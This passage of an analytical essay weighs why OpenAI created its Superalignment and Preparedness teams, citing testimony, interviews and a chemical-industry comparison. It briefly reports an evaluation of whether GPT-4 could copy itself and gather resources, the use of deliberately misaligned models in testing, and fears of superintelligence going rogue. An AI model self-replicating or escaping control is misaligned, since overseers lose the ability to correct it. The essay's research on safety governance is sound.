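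When OpenAI signed a further set of government commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it wrote that they were "aligning with steps we have already taken". This doesn't show that OpenAI took those steps without outside pressure, because a company that had acted under pressure would also like to claim that it had been doing the right thing all along. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* recommends that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the promises changed anything, but the White House never required such reports.

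Mądry gave the senators another reason for Preparedness before he mentioned the commitments: AI development was accelerating across the industry, and OpenAI wanted to "double down" on catastrophic risk. The documents therefore show that OpenAI knew what governments wanted and wanted them to see the teams as a response, but not that it would have had no such teams without government pressure.

### Why a company under pressure might create a team

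Beyond this point, the case for outside pressure has to rely on how organisations usually behave. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued in 2000 that companies can restrain themselves just enough to make a law not worth campaigning for. Suppose campaigners value a strict law at 100 and would have to spend 60 to get it passed. They will campaign, for a net gain of 40. If the companies voluntarily make improvements worth 50, the law would add only another 50, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the campaigners won't pursue it. They gain 50 instead of 40, and the companies avoid half the burden of the law.

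This works only if the voluntary improvements are real, or if campaigners cannot tell that they are not. The theory fits the White House commitments better than it fits Altman's request to the Senate for a licensing agency, since a company hoping to prevent a law does not normally ask for one. Altman may have expected some law to pass and wanted one that OpenAI could accept.

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in 1983 why organisations in the same field become alike. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises their three mechanisms: coercion, through rules and dependence on others; imitation, when nobody knows what works; and professional norms. All three could have operated among the AI companies. Governments sent them the same requests. Nobody knew how to make superhuman AI safe, so each company had reason to look at what the others were doing. OpenAI explained to the British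 government why it had a "Preparedness Framework" rather than a "Responsible Scaling Policy", the term in use elsewhere. In a passage quoted by *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), DiMaggio and Powell said that structures become common more because organisations copy each other than because there is evidence that they work. Professional norms are different because they change what people think is right, so a company that created a team because of them would be acting on its staff's beliefs.

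In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced the idea of ceremonial adoption, in which an organization adds a new structure but leaves its real work unchanged. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* provides a small example. Its researchers contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company.

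Before ChatGPT existed, AI companies had also told outsiders things they did not believe, though under financial rather than political pressure. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 startups. Many thought "AI" was a buzzword with no precise meaning but used it because investors and customers liked it, while trying to keep their own technical work rigorous.

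There is stronger evidence that pressure decides where the money goes. Half of the 26 AI ethics staff interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* described setting priorities by legal risk. Some companies had created well-funded groups to comply with existing or expected laws. Citing regulation was the most effective way to change a product team's mind, and one employee said that a single lawyer could override any amount of objection from executives. Another said that without legal risk there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it made the product worse. During public crises, ethics teams briefly gained much more power, and some of what they set up then lasted.

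Most of these people worked on problems such as bias, where laws already existed or were on the way. Preparedness resembles that work because it tests for dangers that governments had named. Superalignment differs because its subject, superintelligence, never appears in the White House commitments, and a company trying to please officials in July 2023 could have chosen a subject closer to their concerns.

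A company might also want to please outsiders other than regulators. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that a good reputation for safety helps attract talented staff and customers. The paper leaves companies' values out of its analysis of their incentives, on the grounds that AI companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes rise.

### A test in the chemical industry

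The American chemical industry went through something similar in the 1980s. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the whole industry's reputation fell. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all of its roughly 180 members had to adopt. Nash found that trade associations imposed environmental codes like this one only in industries that citizens and government did not trust.

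Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required companies to perform certain functions and employ certain specialists, but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose by how much. A board member called the arrangement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist": members assessed their own progress each year, no outsider had to check, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

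In 2000, King and Lenox used the programme to test two predictions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The first was that members would behave better even without penalties, because of embarrassment in front of other executives, new professional values and shared know-how. The second was that companies would join for the reputation without making the effort, because outsiders could not tell members apart. They compared participants with other chemical companies and concluded that opportunism could overcome even strong pressure to conform.

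Later figures were worse for the programme. Across 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% relative to similar plants whose owners did not take part. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year over the same period. Because dirtier companies might have been more likely to join, the estimate relies partly on which firms belonged to the trade association before the programme existed, since the programme could not have influenced their decision to join the association.

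But outside pressure did change the industry. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle in 2002 (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that chemical companies as a whole had been cleaning up, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. The same pressure had produced both a programme that did not reduce its members' pollution and a real improvement across the industry. By then the association had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme that third parties verified.

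The White House commitments, like the original programme, called for effort without setting a result. Superalignment differed in that OpenAI set a deadline and promised a share of its computing power, so its staff could compare what they received with what was promised. A company that wanted only the appearance of safety had little reason to name a figure, unless it expected nobody to hold it to the promise.

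## The case that leaders' beliefs came first

Several of the people who warned about extinction in 2023 had been giving much the same warning for years, and their companies already had staff working on the danger. Hardly anyone outside the field had been asking for either. If that is right, outside pressure cannot have created the fear or the first safety teams, and the publicity of 2023 mainly gave worried people a larger audience.

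The best evidence for this view is in documents from before ChatGPT's release, because their authors could not have been reacting to it.

### Warnings from before 2023

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, has one of the longest records of concern about AI. In 2011 he called it the "number 1 risk for this century" and said that human extinction would probably occur and that technology would likely play a part, according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. The same year he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he used to ask job applicants how they felt about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. Many found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer,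 said her conversations with him led her to worry about her children's future.

When Google bought DeepMind for more than $500 million in January 2014, it agreed as part of the deal to create a board to review AI safety and ethics. Later that year Hassabis was setting up the board, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. Google had no obvious reason to want this condition, so it probably came from DeepMind.

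Altman wrote two blog posts about superhuman machine intelligence in 2015, when he was running the startup investor Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a machine could kill everyone without being evil. It might simply need resources that people were using, just as people wash off bacteria that are in the way without hating them. Altman thought such a machine was probably still some way off, but he called dismissing the danger for that reason "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

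The second post asked governments to regulate AI through a new agency, require safeguards during development and pay for a lot of safety research. Altman thanked Dario Amodei, among others, for reading drafts. A few months later, according to Galef (2015) in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, Altman said that he would spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety research if he were president, and that he had recently invested in a company doing some.

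These posts count against the theory that Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023 to protect OpenAI from competitors. He had proposed something similar eight years earlier, when he had no AI company to protect. He might have seen a business advantage in the idea by 2023, but that was not why he first proposed it.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI turned the same worries into company policy. It committed to research on making AGI safe and warned that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for precautions. It also promised to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first, which would typically mean a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. It seems unlikely that OpenAI made this promise to satisfy a regulator in 2018.

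OpenAI also used the charter to explain why people who feared AGI would build it. The company said it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This makes the leaders' beliefs harder to test, since the same fear could justify hiring a safety researcher or training a bigger model.

### Safety work before ChatGPT

According to TIME, Legg has led a technical safety team at DeepMind since the company's early days. Jan Leike, who later co-led Superalignment, worked at DeepMind for four years on human feedback and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. He moved to OpenAI in early 2021, according to Filan.

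OpenAI was publicising its alignment work well before ChatGPT. In January 2022 it announced progress on the problem of making AI do what people want. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, explained to Fortune readers that traditional software had hardly posed this problem.

The best figures for OpenAI's staff come from *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (August 2022) by Jacob Hilton, who worked there. He estimated that the company had 100 researchers working on capabilities (making models more powerful), 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Researchers made up around half the organisation, so about a fifth of researchers, and a tenth of all staff, worked on alignment. Altman and Mira Murati reviewed a draft, which makes a large error in the figures less likely but may also have discouraged Hilton from criticising either of them.

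Hilton thought OpenAI's leaders accepted the basic case for worrying about extinction, and he described the company's alignment work as "much more than just a token effort". But the company had more than three capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher, and Hilton wanted it to do more alignment work.

Some of the work depended more on which researchers the company employed than on its leaders. Chris Olah, an experienced safety researcher, led OpenAI's interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Olah went with them, and most of OpenAI's interpretability research stopped. The main alignment team, then seven people, lost nobody to Anthropic. According to Hilton, OpenAI's leaders controlled staffing and resources but largely left particular research directions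 to the researchers.

### The August 2022 plan

Three months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI published the research plan that Superalignment would inherit. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) warned that AGI with the wrong aims "could pose substantial risks to humanity". The plan had three parts:

1. Train models on human feedback. OpenAI had done this with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of an ordinary model 100 times larger, and the extra training used less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3's original training had taken.
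2. Train models to help people judge work that is too hard to judge unaided. When a model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, people found 50% more flaws in them on average.
3. Train models to do alignment research themselves, until people mostly review the results.

OpenAI conceded that the plan gave too little weight to interpretability and robustness (making models behave well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), and that the company was underinvesting in both. It also admitted that an AI good enough to help with alignment research might already be dangerous. Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who wrote the plan, did not expect the models of the time to be capable enough for its third part, but thought it important to start early.

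The company is unlikely to have written this document for politicians. It is technical, advertises research jobs, and explicitly leaves out the question of whose values an AI should follow, which politicians would probably ask about.

### Testing GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center early access to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. Early versions did this poorly in preliminary experiments, and the Center concluded that the model probably could not do it.

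In October 2023, OpenAI told the British government about other, more mixed results. Access to GPT-4 was not enough on its own to let someone develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, but it sometimes saved hours of research. Security experts found that the model could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. In response, OpenAI trained it to refuse malicious hacking requests.

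At least some of this work probably began before ChatGPT came out. Altman said more than six months passed between training GPT-4 and releasing it, which would put the start of the study no later than September 2022. America's standards agency, NIST, did not release its guidance on managing AI risks until January 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*. But Altman's figure doesn't show when OpenAI ran any particular test, and the company could have added some tests over the winter, after seeing how much attention ChatGPT was getting.

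### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft is older than the GPT-4 tests. The board must approve any model above a certain level of capability before either company releases it. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had established the board's procedures in 2021, "well ahead of regulation or external commitments mandating the same". If so, ChatGPT cannot have prompted them. However, Microsoft wrote this two years later for a government whose approval it wanted, and a company can also set up a review because it expects regulators to demand one eventually.

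GPT-4 was the first model that OpenAI considered powerful enough to need the board's approval. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. She did not think the model was very dangerous, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, but she wanted OpenAI to get used to following its own rules while the stakes were low.

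Murati's evidence in the same case was more damaging to Altman. In a recorded deposition, she said he had been untruthful about whether a new model needed the board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. The board's existence therefore supports the claim that people at both companies were thinking about dangerous models in 2021, but it is much weaker evidence that their leaders were willing to let safety concerns delay or block a release.

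### What Superalignment inherited

When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, much of the research programme was almost a year old.

| | OpenAI's alignment work, August 2022 | Superalignment, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | An AI that can do alignment research | The same, as a step towards controlling superintelligence |
| Judging difficult work | AI systems that help people evaluate | The same, plus research on how training carries over to tasks nobody can supervise |
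| Interpretability and robustness | Underfunded, by OpenAI's own account | Both in the plan, with much of the work automated |
| Deliberately misaligned models | Not in the plan | A test of the whole procedure |
| Researchers | About 30, including those working on current models | About 20, perhaps 30 by the end of the year |
| Leadership | Leike | Leike and Sutskever |
| Computing power | No published share | A fifth of what OpenAI had secured |
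| Deadline | None | Four years |

The staff figures need care because OpenAI later split its alignment team. In 2022, one half, "practical alignment", worked on OpenAI's current models, including GPT-4, and the other, "scalable alignment", worked on problems that did not exist yet. Leike told Filan that ChatGPT's success had created a lot of work on improving the product, and that the alignment team was never the right place to do it. The practical work moved to other teams, where he thought more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred, were now involved. The scalable half became Superalignment.

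So the 20 people of July 2023 were not a cut from 30, since many of the 30 had been doing work that now belonged elsewhere. But they were not a sudden expansion either. Leike thought the team was unlikely to grow beyond a hundred in its four years. (In 2026 Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, said that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, but his description included guardrails, investigations and the rules for how models should behave.)

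The largest new element was the computing power, which included chips OpenAI had already ordered as well as those it was using. Leike's comments at the time suggest that he had not taken it for granted. AIwire reported that he was "impressed that OpenAI is willing to allocate resources at this scale". He told Filan that the amount had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but small enough that the company could still train leading models.

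Sutskever's role was only partly new. Hilton wrote in August 2022 that Sutskever had "recently pivoted to spending 50% of his time on safety". By July 2023, according to OpenAI, Sutskever had made superintelligence alignment his core research focus. His shift toward safety work had thus begun before ChatGPT was released and before anyone in Congress was asking about extinction.

Some of the research had changed for scientific reasons. Leike had originally hoped to avoid relying on a model behaving well in situations unlike its training, because neural networks are unreliable there. By 2023 he thought researchers might be able to understand and improve that behaviour. Sutskever had also been raising the question, and OpenAI had recently started a group to study it.

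Preparedness had no single predecessor, but others had done parts of its job. The Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for self-replication, and in July 2023 Leike said that OpenAI's governance team was working out how to evaluate dangerous capabilities. A year earlier, that team had been advising OpenAI's leaders on avoiding existential risk from AI. In October, OpenAI announced a single team to bring this sort of work together. The case for continuity is weaker for Preparedness than for Superalignment, because OpenAI was assembling a team rather than renaming one.

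### Why an old belief cannot explain a new promise

If Altman has feared AI since 2015, his fear explains why OpenAI had alignment researchers, but a constant fear cannot by itself explain why the company promised them a fifth of its computing power in July 2023 rather than in 2019 or 2021. Outside pressure rose sharply in 2023, which could explain the timing, but it rose for all the leading companies at once, so it cannot by itself explain any differences in how they responded.

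Defenders of the belief explanation can reply that events affected only the timing of actions that leaders' beliefs already favored. A leader might have decided years earlier to spend more on safety as AI came closer to human ability. Spending would then jump whenever the technology did, without any change in policy. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's leaders thought this way. Before Hilton wrote his post, they had told staff at several company-wide meetings that safety efforts would need to grow over time, and the August plan prepared for models more capable than any OpenAI then had.

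This reply is plausible, but if any event can set the date, the theory fits every possible date. It also doesn't identify the event. Progress in the models could have set the date without political pressure, but if hearings and news coverage set it, outside pressure still made a difference.

The subject of the Superalignment team's research is better evidence of why OpenAI formed it than the date is. The team worked on a problem that was not in the White House commitments. Its central idea, an AI that does alignment research, came from a plan OpenAI had published before ChatGPT. The Preparedness team is harder to explain by leaders' earlier beliefs, because its work more closely matched what governments wanted.

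Leaders' beliefs also do little to explain how much they promised to safety research. A leader who thinks AI could end humanity might give it 5% of the company's resources or 50%, and Hilton's figures show how much other work can continue despite sincere worry. Even if conviction led leaders to choose safety research, pressure or money could have determined the size of the promise.

### Why an early date does not prove sincerity

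The founders of AI companies had people to please long before politicians took an interest, because they needed investors and a small number of sought-after researchers.

OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected to need "substantial resources", and its ideals seem to have helped it hire. Hilton had the impression that only a minority of employees had joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI, but that significantly more had joined to reduce risk of some kind or because of other principles in the charter. Concern about extinction was more common among people hired into safety jobs. A company that wanted to hire such people had good reason to sound worried, whether or not its leaders were. Legg's questions to applicants also selected for people who took AGI seriously, though he risked putting some applicants off.

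It is less clear that talk of extinction helped to raise money. 1843's *DeepMind and Google* reported that the investor Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind first raised. Thiel believed in AGI even more fervently than Hassabis, and had said his greatest fear was that it would take too long to arrive. Legg's warnings would have done little to win over an investor like that, which makes it more likely that Legg meant them.

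Altman could fear AI and still be enthusiastic about its commercial prospects. In the 2015 interview that Galef reported, he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world but that "there'll be great companies" first. The remark was partly a joke, and he helped found OpenAI within the year. His blog posts may have been both sincere and useful to him, since he would soon be recruiting AI researchers.

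OpenAI has argued that a founder's early warnings can be self-serving. At the 2026 trial, its lawyer implied that Musk, a co-founder, became more worried about safety whenever someone else was in control, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* recounted that Musk also had to answer for calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses". OpenAI was defending itself and wanted to discredit him. But if a long record of warnings doesn't establish Musk's motives, it doesn't establish Altman's either.

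In March 2026 Hilton added a note to his post saying that he no longer held many of the opinions in it, and that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". His judgement that the leaders cared about extinction depends partly on trusting them, but his headcounts do not.

Promises that could cost a company money are more convincing than blog posts, and OpenAI made at least one before ChatGPT. All its investors signed legal papers stating that its mission took precedence over profit and that it might never make a profit, which could have put investors off. However, Fortune (2026) reported that in late 2024 OpenAI accepted $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured to let investors own shares with uncapped profits. Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, sees a later change to OpenAI's mission statement as evidence that the company chose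 profit over safety. If he is right, its priorities had shifted by then, but the founders may still have meant what they wrote when there was much less money to give up.

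## The case that new capabilities, money and hiring explain both

A long-held fear of AI cannot by itself explain why OpenAI made a new promise in July 2023. By then politicians had taken an interest in AI, but OpenAI had also built GPT-4, ChatGPT was bringing in customers and investors, and rival companies wanted to hire the same small group of researchers. Any of these other changes could have led a company to talk about danger and pay people to work on it, even without political pressure.

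New capabilities would have led to the warnings and the safety teams by changing what people believed, but money and competition for staff could have led a company to create a safety team whatever its leaders believed.

### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

The best evidence that the models themselves changed people's minds comes from two scientists who had no AI company to protect. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google when he began issuing warnings, and Yoshua Bengio was an academic in Montreal.

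Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had already read a draft of *Human Compatible* in 2019. In that book, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that people could lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio understood the argument but carried on with his research because he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away.

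When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more struck by its command of language and its appearance of reasoning, and GPT-4 reasoned even better. He had argued in his papers that such systems lacked some necessary ingredients, yet he thought OpenAI had probably made no fundamental changes and had mainly used more computing power and more or better data. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

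Russell made the same argument in 2023 as in 2019, but the models' capabilities had changed Bengio's mind about how soon it would matter.

Hinton changed his mind partly because of PaLM, a Google language model he knew from work. He told Lazarus, who interviewed him for The Spectator, that PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and "That shocked me." Until then he had more or less ignored the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. He was also impressed by GPT-4, which he thought had far more general knowledge than any person but was worse at reasoning (Taylor, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*).

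Hinton's main argument was that digital systems in general share knowledge faster than people do. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it immediately, whereas people have to teach one another slowly. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). By May 2023 he thought the danger was "serious and fairly close" (AI Business, *Going Beyond Sci-Fi*).

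Hinton gave his age as one reason for leaving Google, but he also wanted to speak freely. This is some evidence against the theory that the warnings were marketing, since an employee who thought his warnings would help sell Google's products would have had less reason to leave before giving them. Bengio described a different obstacle to speaking out, which is that AI researchers have a reason to look for reassuring arguments because it is painful to accept that their life's work may be destructive.

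Both men were exposed to the publicity, however. Bengio took the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust, according to Time, and public attention was growing during those months. By August he was citing a talk that Hinton had given in May, so worried scientists were influencing one another. Yann LeCun could use the same models but did not sign the extinction statement, so experts could interpret the evidence from GPT-4 differently. The cases of Hinton and Bengio show that people could become more worried in 2023 for reasons unrelated to regulation, but not that the companies' chief executives did.

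### Why Sutskever turned to alignment

Ilya Sutskever is more relevant because he helped lead one of the teams. According to *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023), he told MIT Technology Review in October 2023 that his new focus was preventing a superintelligence from going rogue, and that one might exist within ten years. Business Today (2023), drawing on the same interview, reported that he set up the team with Jan Leike because of the prospect of machines that could outsmart people.

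Sutskever told Time that AI systems would eventually become so capable that "we will not be able to understand them." He wanted researchers to instil values in them before then, so that the systems would feel about people the way parents feel about their babies.

He gave these explanations after the team was formed, while it was recruiting, so they are weaker evidence than what he did earlier. Leike told Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that OpenAI had GPT-4 for eight months before releasing it, so its staff had the model by about July 2022. In August 2022, Jacob Hilton wrote that Sutskever had recently begun to spend half his time on safety. GPT-4 may well have been the reason, but this is an inference from the dates, and Sutskever could have decided before he saw the model.

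Unlike Hinton and Bengio, Sutskever had a large financial interest in an AI company. He testified in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. That stake gave him a reason to want OpenAI to look responsible, but also to want it to sell as much as possible. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg in November 2023 that he had disagreed with Altman about how quickly to commercialise its products. In his 2026 testimony he still called Superalignment's work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", as *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported.

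### What growth can explain

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. Neither company gave an exact figure, but Quartz repeated a Semafor report that the investment was $10 billion. Microsoft (2023) promised to spend more on supercomputers for OpenAI's research. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the investment would help it develop AI that was "increasingly safe, useful, and powerful", but did not set aside any of the money for safety.

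OpenAI then grew extremely fast. People adopted ChatGPT "on a scale that no one predicted", according to Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Friar is OpenAI's chief financial officer, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reported the company's figures:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, in gigawatts | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
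| Revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | More than $20 billion |

According to the Observer, Altman said OpenAI had 375 employees in January 2023, and LinkedIn showed more than 2,000 by mid-2024. OpenAI had more than 600 at the end of 2023, based on the result of RyanBeck's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will OpenAI have fewer than the following numbers of employees* (2023).

A company growing this quickly hires in most departments, including safety. The invented numbers below show what could happen at a company that starts with 300 employees, 30 of whom work on safety, and then doubles in size.

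| | Total staff | Safety staff | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Safety grows with the company | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Safety becomes a higher priority | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| Safety falls behind | 600 | 45 | 7.5% |

In every case the company can truthfully announce that it has hired more safety staff. If it ends up with 60 safety staff, growth explains all 30 new jobs. If it ends up with 120, growth explains 30 of the 90 new jobs and a change in priorities explains the other 60. If it ends up with 45, it has 15 more than before but 15 fewer than if it had kept their share of staff constant.

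The share of OpenAI's employees working on safety depends on who is counted. About a tenth of all employees worked on alignment in August 2022, according to Hilton's figures. Leike expected Superalignment to have perhaps 30 people by the end of 2023, which would have been less than 5% of the company. But he told Wiblin that more than 100 people at OpenAI were working on alignment if one counted everyone involved in reinforcement learning from human feedback, up from three or five two years earlier. By that count, the share had risen to perhaps a fifth. However, much of this work was meant to improve ChatGPT as a product, so it falls outside the usual meaning of a safety team.

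Even if safety's share of staff did fall, that would not prove that OpenAI cared less about safety. A company with millions of new customers needs many more salespeople and support staff, but not proportionally more alignment researchers. It is fairer to compare the number of safety researchers with the number of researchers who make models more powerful, as Hilton did.

Growth also made the promise of computing power easier to keep. A fifth of the 0.2 gigawatts OpenAI had in 2023 is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of its 2025 capacity. The true amount was larger because the promise also covered chips on order. Even if those orders had brought the total to the full 0.6 gigawatts OpenAI had in 2024, a fifth would have been 0.12 gigawatts, or about 6% of its 2025 capacity. A company that expected to grow could therefore promise a large share of its computing power in 2023 and need only a small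 share to keep that promise two years later.

But growth alone does not explain the size of the promise. OpenAI's computing capacity was roughly tripling each year, so alignment research would have received about three times as much after a year even with the same share. Leike told Wiblin that the new commitment was "not just like a 3x, but a lot more than that". If he was right, OpenAI had promised alignment a larger share of its computing, and it must have had a reason other than growth.

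### Could alignment research pay for itself?

One possible reason is that alignment research had started to make money. Leike told Filan that training on human feedback had made models much more commercially valuable, which made companies more willing to fund the research behind such techniques. He expected this to continue because customers would prefer an AI that did what they wanted.

A company could have this motive even if its chief executive was not afraid and no senator was threatening it. The motive fits the work on ChatGPT well, but it fits Superalignment less well, because that team was studying how to control systems that OpenAI did not yet have and could not sell. One of Wiblin's listeners asked why the team would do commercially useful work when other people would do it anyway. Leike replied that he wanted to solve the problem whether or not the solution made money, and that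 some of the research would not be commercially useful.

### Competing for researchers

AI companies were fighting over researchers long before 2023. Elon Musk recalled that persuading Sutskever to leave Google for OpenAI in 2015 was "one of the toughest recruiting battles I've ever had", as Mollman reported. By 2023 a safety researcher who was unhappy at OpenAI could go to Google DeepMind or Anthropic. (The movement goes both ways. OpenAI hired its current head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic in February 2026, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.)

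The Superalignment announcement was partly a job advertisement. OpenAI asked for research engineers and scientists, and told people who had succeeded in machine learning but never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!" Leike expected to hire at least ten people by the end of the year. To recruit Wiblin's listeners, he told them that the problem was important, that the team had a "lot of resources", and that OpenAI was "really backing us".

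A warning and a well-funded team could attract researchers in different ways. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone may hesitate to work for a company that dismisses the idea, so a chief executive's public agreement that the danger is real helps with hiring. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, so the signatures gave applicants little reason to choose one of these companies over another. A promise of computing power did give them a reason, because alignment researchers need it for large experiments and few other employers could supply as much.

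Having a separate team also addresses a worry that Leike said was common among people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They feared that joining an AI company would mean speeding up a dangerous technology. Leike advised them, "don't apply to the Capabilities team", but he would not promise that alignment research would have no effect on capabilities.

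Leike also saw how warnings could help with recruitment. When Wiblin asked about people who say alignment is impossible, Leike said they were "indirectly doing recruiting for us" because they drew attention to the problem. He was talking about the team's critics, not Altman's signature, but the same reasoning applies to any prominent warning.

None of this establishes that OpenAI created the team in order to recruit. Any new team needs staff, so OpenAI would probably have advertised whatever its motive. Leike also said that most of the people he hoped to hire had never worked on alignment, because so few people had. If OpenAI was trying to please researchers who were already worried, it was most likely trying to keep those it already employed.

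If companies funded safety teams to recruit researchers, the researchers' belief in the risk still influenced the spending. A cynical chief executive might pay for a safety team because talented employees would otherwise leave. The leaders themselves would not need to be afraid, just as they would not if outside pressure explained everything, but the team would be staffed by people who meant to do the work.

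### Separating these causes from outside pressure

These causes lead to different expectations about when a company would act and what its new team would study.

| Main cause | When the company would act | What the team would study |
|---|---|---|
| Outside pressure | When governments begin to ask questions | Dangers that governments have named |
| New capabilities | When staff see what a new model can do, possibly before its release | Dangers that better models bring closer |
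| Money | When the company can afford it | Mostly what its researchers studied before |
| Competition for staff | When rivals are hiring or employees may leave | Problems that researchers care about |

If these explanations are right, a safety team could also decline for reasons other than politicians losing interest. A team that depends on spare money is at risk when chips are scarce, and a team meant to keep particular researchers loses its purpose if they leave. But a team created because of new capabilities should grow as the models improve.

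These causes are very hard to tell apart in the first half of 2023 because each strengthened the others. Public attention brought ChatGPT more users, and their payments helped OpenAI buy computing power. OpenAI could use that power to build better models, which attracted still more attention. Bengio signed the pause letter after the models worried him, and so added to the pressure on the companies.

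People inside the companies could also use that pressure. Leike thought it would probably have been better to release ChatGPT a little later, but he was "honestly really happy" with how much it had advanced the discussion of AI's risks. When Wiblin asked about OpenAI's promise of computing power, Leike said of the company's leaders that "Nobody forced them to" make it. No law required it, but Leike was also hoping to hire some of Wiblin's listeners, and a company can respond to public attention without being forced to.

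For most of the second half of 2022, OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 but the public did not have ChatGPT. New capabilities could therefore have influenced Sutskever's move towards safety and OpenAI's August research plan, but the public attention that followed ChatGPT's release could not have. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety work only after it had received both that attention and Microsoft's new investment, so it is impossible to tell from the date of the promise which of the two mattered more.

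## Whether the teams were planned before the pressure arrived

Many months can pass between a company thinking of a safety team, giving it people and computing power, and announcing it. Even if a company had the idea a year earlier, outside pressure in the spring of 2023 could have led it to fund the team or to announce it that July.

There was very little outside pressure before ChatGPT's release, and most of the pressure from governments came in the spring of 2023. A plan for a safety team is therefore good evidence against pressure as the cause if it dates from 2022, but one from June 2023 is consistent with almost any explanation.

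### The idea behind Superalignment

OpenAI published Superalignment's central idea, an AI that does alignment research, in August 2022, so ChatGPT's success cannot have produced it. Work on the idea seems to have continued over the following year. Leike told Filan in July 2023 that OpenAI had "tried a whole bunch" to get useful alignment research out of GPT-4, but that the model was not smart enough. He gave no dates, but OpenAI had GPT-4 from about July 2022, so some of these attempts may have come before ChatGPT.

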